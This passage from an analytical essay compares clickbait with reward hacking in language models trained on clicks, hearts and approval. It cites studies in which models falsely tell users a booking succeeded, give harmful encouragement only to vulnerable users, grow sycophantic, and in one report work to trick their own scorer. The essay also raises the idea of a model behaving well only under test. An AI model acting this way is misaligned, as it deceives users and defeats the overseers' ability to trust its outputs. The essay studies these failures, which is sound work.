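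David Manheim replied that conflicting goals or poor coordination only set off failures that a single agent could also cause. If so, "adversarial" describes why a failure began, while the other three names describe how it works. A rewritten headline can be both adversarial and causal, and a publisher's choice of the best of 25 headlines can be both adversarial and regressional. Classifying a failure therefore can't settle whether creators or the ranking model caused it, because calling it "adversarial" already assumes an answer.

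### Remedies for noise and remedies for gaming

The standard remedy for regressional error is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average according to how noisy it is. In the worked example without gaming, this means halving every metric. The platform then no longer overestimates the items it selects, but it still selects the same ones, because halving every score doesn't change their order.

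Shrinkage changes the order when some items are noisier than others. Suppose headlines get clicks from 5% of viewers on average, and the platform gives this average the weight of 100 views. A headline with 10 clicks from 100 views then drops from a click rate of 10% to an estimated 7.5%, while one with 900 clicks from 10,000 views stays at about 9.0%, so the platform correctly ranks the one with more evidence higher. Demski and Garrabrant give a more extreme case, in which the metric is equally likely to be the goal plus 10 or the goal minus 10, and the goal is rarely far from zero. A metric of either 11 or −9 then suggests a goal of about 1, and a good estimate removes nearly all the noise.

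Shrinkage works less well on the gamed pool, where a boost of 3 is too small to stand out. An item with a metric of 2 has a 19% chance of being gamed, and one with a metric of 3.5 has a 69% chance. The expected goal value is 0.71 for both, so a platform that estimates both correctly still can't tell which is better.

It needs better information or less gaming. Suppose that it averages clicks with another signal, such as a reader survey, that is equally noisy but has independent errors, and still selects 1% of the items:

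| Metric | Gaming by 10% of producers | Mean goal of selected items |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | none | 1.88 |
| Clicks | add 3 | 1.29 |
| Clicks | add 1.5 | 1.67 |
| Clicks and survey | none | 2.18 |
| Clicks and survey | add 3 to clicks only | 1.84 |
| Clicks and survey | add 3 to both | 1.45 |

Better measurement helps against gaming as well as noise, and it helps most while creators can influence only one of the two signals. Most of that gain disappears if they learn to influence both, so a change of rule may work well at first and then become less effective. Halving gaming also helps, but Immorlica and colleagues showed that making tricks harder can backfire when readers reject poor content.

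Demski and Garrabrant describe quantilization as a remedy for extremal failures. The platform picks at random from a larger top group instead of taking only the highest-scoring items. If the metric overestimates items in a trusted pool by c on average, it can overestimate items picked from the top fraction f by at most c/f on average. Picking from the top 10% instead of the top 1% makes this limit ten times lower. In the worked example without gaming, it would also reduce the mean goal from 1.88 to 1.24, which is worth accepting only if the highest scores are unreliable. The limit depends on a trusted pool, and when creators adapt, last year's pool no longer represents what they are making.

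### Do the remedies conflict?

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, argue that a platform should deliberately put less weight on data that people can manipulate. In their model, a website's owner can inflate the signal that the platform observes, and does so more when reach depends on it more:

reach = β × signal + constant

signal = quality + β × gaming ability

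Gaming ability varies between owners. If it didn't, the platform could correct for it by subtracting the same amount from everyone. The platform wants reach to match quality. When quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the platform's average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴ with the best choice of constant.

| How the platform chooses β | β | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
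| Ignores the signal | 0 | 1.00 |
| Commits to the best value in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Keeps refitting to new data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Fits once, to data from before anyone gamed | 1 | 1.00 |

Trusting data from before the gaming began is as bad here as ignoring the data. Refitting the model as people adapt removes most of the loss. Committing to a weight of 0.59 is slightly better still, but engineers would have to keep it even though the data collected under it fit a weight of 0.74. Switching to 0.74 would bring the gaming back. Multiplying every score by 0.59 would not change the order of a feed that sorts by a single score, so a platform would have to give clicks less weight relative to signals that are harder to inflate, or make exposure rise less steeply with score.

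Shrinking estimates to correct for noise and lowering weights to limit gaming both mean relying less on the data. Frankel and Kartik stress that their reason for lowering weights is unrelated to overfitting, so a platform with unlimited clean click records would still need to lower them.

In the model of regularisation by Wang and colleagues, competition between creators points the other way. A small case based on their formulas shows why. A user values popular content at 0.8 and niche content at 0.6. The platform estimates these tastes from the user's ratings of nine popular items and one niche item. Stronger regularisation, λ, pulls both estimates towards zero, but it pulls harder on the niche estimate, which has less data behind it. Leaving out noise, the user gets:

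| λ | Value to the user, fixed content | Value to the user, creators adapt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

With fixed content, the platform only has to identify which of the two types the user prefers, which it does correctly at every λ. Regularisation can even help when ratings are noisy, because without it the platform might wrongly recommend a niche item worth 0.6. When creators adapt, their content reproduces any distortion in the estimate. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, when users preferred popular content, any λ of 10 or more was best for fixed content, while values between 0 and 1 were best under competition. When users preferred niche content, weak regularisation was best in both settings.

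The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues regularise the platform's estimate of what users want, while Frankel and Kartik reduce the weight on a signal about what creators offer. In the model by Wang and colleagues, the platform sees exactly what each item contains, so a creator can rank higher only by making something closer to what the platform thinks the user wants. In Frankel and Kartik's model, creators respond only by gaming the signal. Many real creators can do either. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) studies a firm that sets an acceptance threshold for people who can fake their scores or truly improve. Unlike some earlier work, it also lets qualified people do both, which suits clickbait because good articles can also have misleading headlines.

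When a platform uses clicks for both purposes, the two conflict. Relying more heavily on clicks to learn a reader's tastes in detail also gives creators a larger reward for teasing headlines. The platform can reduce the conflict by learning tastes mainly from what people do after they open an article, when the headline has less influence, and by giving the click itself a low weight in the ranking.

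## What each explanation implies for AI trained on proxy rewards

A platform can give clicks less weight in its ranking, and companies that train language models have a similar choice about their own proxies. These companies want accurate, useful answers, but no program can measure those qualities directly, so they usually rely on a reward model, which scores answers in place of human judges. Engineers build it by asking people which of two answers they prefer and training a model to predict their choices.

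Engineers can use the reward model in two ways, and each resembles one explanation of clickbait. In best-of-n sampling, they generate n outputs from an unchanged model and keep the one the reward model scores highest. The reward model then acts like a ranking model sorting a fixed pool of content. In reinforcement learning, they use the scores to train the model itself. High-scoring outputs become more likely, much as traffic from Facebook led publishers to write more teasing headlines.

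Researchers have tried both approaches with headlines. *LOLA* (2024) presents a method for choosing among existing headlines without rewriting them, using records of 17,618 tests with 77,245 headlines. A language model predicts how often people will click on each headline. The system treats that prediction as if it came from a certain number of earlier views and updates it as real clicks arrive.

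Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Clickbait?*, trained a program to write headlines. They built a scorer that distinguished online headlines with many comments from headlines written by a summarisation program, and used its score as the reward. Maximising the score produced unnatural phrases rather than sensational headlines. They had to balance the reward against ordinary training on existing text, after which human judges rated 60.8% of the program's headlines as sensational. A program trained on a proxy reward can learn to write high-scoring gibberish that a publisher would not post, unless another part of its training discourages it.

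### How far a reward model can be pushed

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens as a policy learns to score higher on a reward model. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. This let them measure quality as often as they liked, but only as judged by the gold model.

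They tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, which measures how much its output probabilities have changed. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold score follows two different curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, α is how fast the score rises at first, and β is how fast the gain wears off. Each method has its own α and β, but in both the gold score rises to a peak and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

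For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold score changes as follows:

| Number of samples (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Best-of-n can't move far from the starting policy, because taking 6,000 times as many samples less than triples the distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 samples and then tested it successfully at 60,000. Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. In these experiments it reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n, but it can also continue long after the peak.

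The results support the remedies that follow from the ranking-model explanation. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, while a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping training early. A larger policy didn't exploit the reward model more than a smaller one, but the experiments covered only two sizes.

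Gao and colleagues connect α with regressional Goodhart and β with extremal Goodhart, since an optimised policy produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart, because their models were not powerful enough to actively manipulate the proxy, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that were. Their reinforcement learning therefore changed the writer without giving it aims of its own, so it is an incomplete test of the creator explanation.

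### The same outputs with different weights

Later theory suggests that best-of-n and reinforcement learning are more alike than the comparison with clickbait implies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. They analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

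starting probability × e^(b × reward)

where b is the strength of the optimisation. Best-of-n also multiplies each starting probability by a weight, which depends on how the output's reward ranks among the alternatives. Neither method can produce an output whose starting probability is zero. In this idealised form, reinforcement learning acts like a stricter ranking of everything the writer might have written.

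The formula also gives a value for k, the advantage that ranking gave clickbait in earlier examples. Suppose 5% of a model's headlines are teasing and each scores 1 point more than any plain headline. If b is 1, k is about 2.7 and the teasing share rises to 12.5%. If b is 3, k is about 20 and the share rises to 51%. The same k would have almost no effect if the model hardly ever wrote teasing headlines to begin with.

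Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation amplifies a bias but doesn't create it. The bias must come from the reward, and a reward model can learn it from human judges who prefer agreement. In their experiments, answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user often received different rewards, and these gaps caused behaviour to drift in every configuration they considered.

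Training in many small steps still differs from selection in practice, because it can make rare tricks common. Suppose a trick appears in one output in a million. In best-of-n with 1,000 samples, the trick would be among the samples only about once in 1,000 attempts. If it turns up during training and each round triples its odds, 13 rounds will raise its share to about 61%. The trick was possible from the start, as the theory requires, but someone choosing from a few samples would almost certainly not have seen it. Creators who copy each other could make a rare headline style common in the same way.

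### Writing for clicks

Meta has trained a language model, AdLlama, to write ad text that gets clicks. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. AdLlama suggests variations of an advertiser's text. The researchers collected past ads that differed only in their wording, marked the version with the higher click rate as better, and trained a reward model on these pairs. They then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama, with a penalty on length because its text tended to be too long.

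The reward model effectively learned how much the wording alone affects clicks. Wang, Feng and colleagues estimated a similar effect from a video's title and cover so that they could subtract it from a ranking, whereas Meta trained a model to write text that maximises this effect. More clicks don't necessarily mean more deception, because clearer wording can also help people recognise a product they want.

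In a ten-week test in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to AdLlama or to a model trained to imitate selected ads. AdLlama raised click rates by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%. The number of times Facebook showed the ads did not change significantly.

Better writing may not explain the whole gain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (about 19.9 each, compared with 16.8), though not more ads. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so it had more to choose from. The experiment measures the combined effect of a changed writer and a ranking system, as records of clickbait on Facebook did.

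Jiang and colleagues call clicks a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear training signal. They mainly measured clicks, views, ads and variations, which don't show whether the text was accurate or buyers were satisfied. The study is therefore good evidence that training on clicks produces more clicks, but it doesn't show that the model learned to write clickbait.

### Competing for an audience

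In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did measure deception. They trained two small language models, a Qwen and a Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the version most readers preferred. This is best-of-n with two samples, except that each choice also changes the model that writes the messages.

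A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the readers' comments. The table shows this method's results on new products, candidates and stories. The win rate is how often simulated readers preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's.

| Task and model | Win rate | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
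| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. The Llama model's disinformation fell on the same task. Still, most of the measured problems increased despite instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

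The abstract makes the tradeoff look clearer than it is by pairing a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation. The first figure is for Llama with text feedback, and the second is for Qwen without it. In the sales task without text feedback, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% while its win rate rose by only 0.08 percentage points, so the extra misrepresentation won almost no additional customers. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from the readers' choices and how much from the extra training.

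In one case, the gains in persuasion carried over to people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). However, another language model judged whether the messages were deceptive, and the simulated readers could not find out later that a product was disappointing. Real customers can return a product, which would give a seller some reason to describe it accurately.

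### Writing for hearts and approval

Meta has also trained a chatbot on its users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicts whether someone will give a reply a heart, which people do for about one message in 1,000. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, keeping the helpfulness weight at 0.7 and the safety weight at 0.3.

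| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

The larger increase is about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts rose, and both versions scored lower on safety than the version trained without hearts. When optimisation went too far, the chatbot repeatedly closed with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which resemble engagement bait more than clickbait.

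The reward model predicted hearts accurately. Across ten earlier chatbot versions that Meta had not trained for hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. A better predictor of hearts would not have prevented the farewells, since people often gave hearts when ending a conversation happily. A warm goodbye may result from a conversation that went well, but adding one doesn't make a conversation useful. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot, a correlation that training for hearts could weaken.

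Approval can also reward more serious deception. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The four settings were therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice on risky actions, and political questions. The main model had already had safety training and rarely behaved badly at the start, except in some conversations about risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

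In the booking setting, the booking tool failed, but the user could not see this. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This is similar to a misleading headline, which is also rewarded before the reader sees the article.

The model could also learn to treat users differently. In the therapy setting, when only 2% of simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, it learned to give it to those users and behave properly with the rest. A newspaper usually writes one headline for everyone, and a ranking model selects who sees it. A chatbot does both, so it can write something different for each reader. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change from the original model, and showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

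Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and they describe the simulation of advice about risky actions as unrealistic. Their results show what training can do when some people reward harmful answers, but not how many people would reward them.

OpenAI encountered a milder version of the problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

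Trials with a small number of users looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The trials relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training, so they were unlikely to reveal that users were rewarding the wrong thing. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

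Several changes reached users at once, so the account can't show how much the ratings contributed. As at Facebook, though, staff changed the weights on several signals and the system's behaviour shifted in a direction they had not intended.

### Better measurement or a scorer that keeps up

If ranking models were mainly responsible for clickbait, the lesson for AI is to improve the reward and optimise it less strongly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreement to stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the headline example, subtracting 1 point from each teasing headline would bring k back to 1 and keep the share of teasing headlines at 5%. It would not reduce that share, and it would require a reliable way to identify teasing headlines.

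*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) applies a similar idea to news. One scorer steers the language model towards engaging wording and another steers it away from clickbait. Both act only while the model is writing, without retraining it. Editors can adjust the two weights to get anything from a neutral paraphrase to a livelier headline. But a language model wrote the clickbait examples using a predefined set of tactics, so the clickbait scorer may miss new tactics.

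The creator explanation suggests that the benefits of a better metric won't last. If creators learn to exploit whatever a platform measures, a policy trained hard enough against a frozen reward model will probably learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes too. Adding a clickbait scorer to the reward would give the policy another scorer to exploit. On this view, engineers have to keep collecting new judgements as the policy changes.

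Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning shows how much this could help. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, moving a distance of 10 against a single reward model gives a gold score of only 0.8. Splitting that distance into four equal stages, with a new reward model for each, gives 6.3. The calculation assumes that each new reward model works as well as the first and that the distances add up. It also can't hold for arbitrarily small stages, because the gold score would then grow without limit. But it agrees with Frankel and Kartik's result that refitting a model as people adapt removes much of the loss.

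New ratings don't help if the raters reward the wrong answers. Williams and colleagues collected ratings of the latest version of the model in every round, and harmful behaviour still increased. New ratings can correct a reward model that mispredicts what people will approve of, but they can't correct for people who approve of a bad answer because, for example, they don't know that their booking failed. Keeping click predictions up to date has the same limit.

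Filtering the training data had mixed results for a similar reason. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

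The two lessons therefore apply to different errors. The experiments by Gao and colleagues concern a reward model that wrongly predicts its judge's ratings. But users really did give Meta's chatbot more hearts and respond well to GPT-4o in trials, so the main fault there was probably the choice of target. In such cases, the most useful remedy is a signal that arrives after the user has learned whether the answer was good, such as whether a booking exists or a program runs. Platforms made a similar change when they moved from clicks to surveys and reading time. Such signals can also mislead if a policy can influence them.

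### One policy and many rivals

Gaming is easier for a policy to learn than for a crowd of creators, and easier to undo. Training changes the policy directly in response to scores, whereas a publisher sees only its own traffic and has to guess what caused it. Han and colleagues report that one training run took about 10,000 steps over one or two days.

Creators also risk losing readers, who can cancel a subscription or refuse their content. A policy has no reputation or income to lose, so only the reward and any penalties in its training discourage a trick.

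When publishers compete, a platform can respond to misleading headlines from one by showing articles from another. Best-of-n sampling has no honest answer to select if a single policy supplies every answer and has learned the same trick for all of them. However, a company owns its policy and can restore an earlier version. OpenAI took about 24 hours to fully withdraw its GPT-4o update, while Facebook could not make thousands of publishers go back to writing as they had before 2012.

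Whether a policy's gaming counts as adversarial depends on whether the policy needs a goal of its own to do it. A chatbot can learn to end replies with "Sending Love" without such a goal, because training makes whatever earns hearts more likely. A publisher can similarly copy successful headlines without understanding why they work, though unlike the chatbot it usually wants the income.

Williams and colleagues looked for signs of intent by having trained models write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and it often showed a willingness to deceive users for their own benefit. But such text may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer, so they drew no firm conclusion about intent. The ratings alone were enough to produce the targeting of vulnerable users, though it may look like a plan to avoid detection.

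A policy therefore doesn't need a goal to cause harm, but having one would affect which safeguards work. A policy without a goal mostly repeats what its training rewarded, so engineers have a good chance of finding the problem by checking conversations like those in training. A policy with its own aims might behave well whenever it detected a test and use tricks that training had never rewarded. That possibility is harder to dismiss than it was in 2022, because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers OpenAI agents that worked for days on ways to trick their own scorer.

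Because of these differences, the analogy is most useful for predicting which outputs a proxy will favour, and less useful for predicting how quickly a policy will adapt or whether it will resist correction. It also can't settle how much of a failure to blame on the reward and how much on the policy, because when each responds to the other, their joint effect is hard to divide, as it is with clickbait.

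### Search systems that write answers

Publishers compete to be cited by search systems that write answers, whereas a single policy has no competitors. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* models this competition as a game in which each publisher gains from being cited but is penalized for moving away from its original document. In the model, the answer combines the platform's own estimate with the average of the documents closest to the question. A publisher that edits its page can therefore change both who is cited and the content of the answer.

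A small example shows why such a system may never settle. Documents and answers are points on a line from 0 to 1. The question and the platform's own estimate are both at 0.5, and the answer is halfway between that estimate and the average of two documents. Publisher A starts at 0.6 and publisher B at 0.8. The publisher whose document is closest to the answer is cited and gains 1, and a publisher that moves loses 8 times the squared distance from its starting point.

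1. The answer is at 0.6, so A gets the citation.
2. B moves to 0.58, which shifts the answer to 0.545. B now gets the citation and gains 0.61 after costs.
3. A moves to 0.5 and wins the citation back. B can't get closer, and sharing the citation would not cover its costs, so it returns to 0.8.
4. A returns to 0.6, where it can win without paying anything, and B has a reason to move again.

The paper proves that some games of this kind, where the closest document gets every citation, have no stable outcome. It finds a relatively narrow family of rules for dividing citations that guarantees a stable outcome. The theory used in the paper doesn't guarantee one under a smoother rule that gives every publisher some chance of a citation, but simulations of that rule usually reached one.

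A stable outcome isn't always better for users. In the simulations, some unstable rules gave publishers and users more combined benefit than stable ones did. Users in the model benefit when the answer is relevant to the question and the citations are relevant to the answer. The model doesn't include misleading pages, so it can't show whether publishers would write something like clickbait for these systems.

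A company could also train the model that writes the answers on users' approval. Publishers would then adapt to what the model cites, while training would adapt the model to what users like. A page that exaggerates could gain citations because the model had learned that users prefer confident answers, even if the page's publisher had never studied the system. Researchers could separate the two effects with two tests, first giving the same pages to models trained on different rewards, then keeping one model fixed while publishers revise their pages. The *CHASE* simulation did something like the second test with a fixed ranker, but neither test alone would show what happens when the model and the pages change together.
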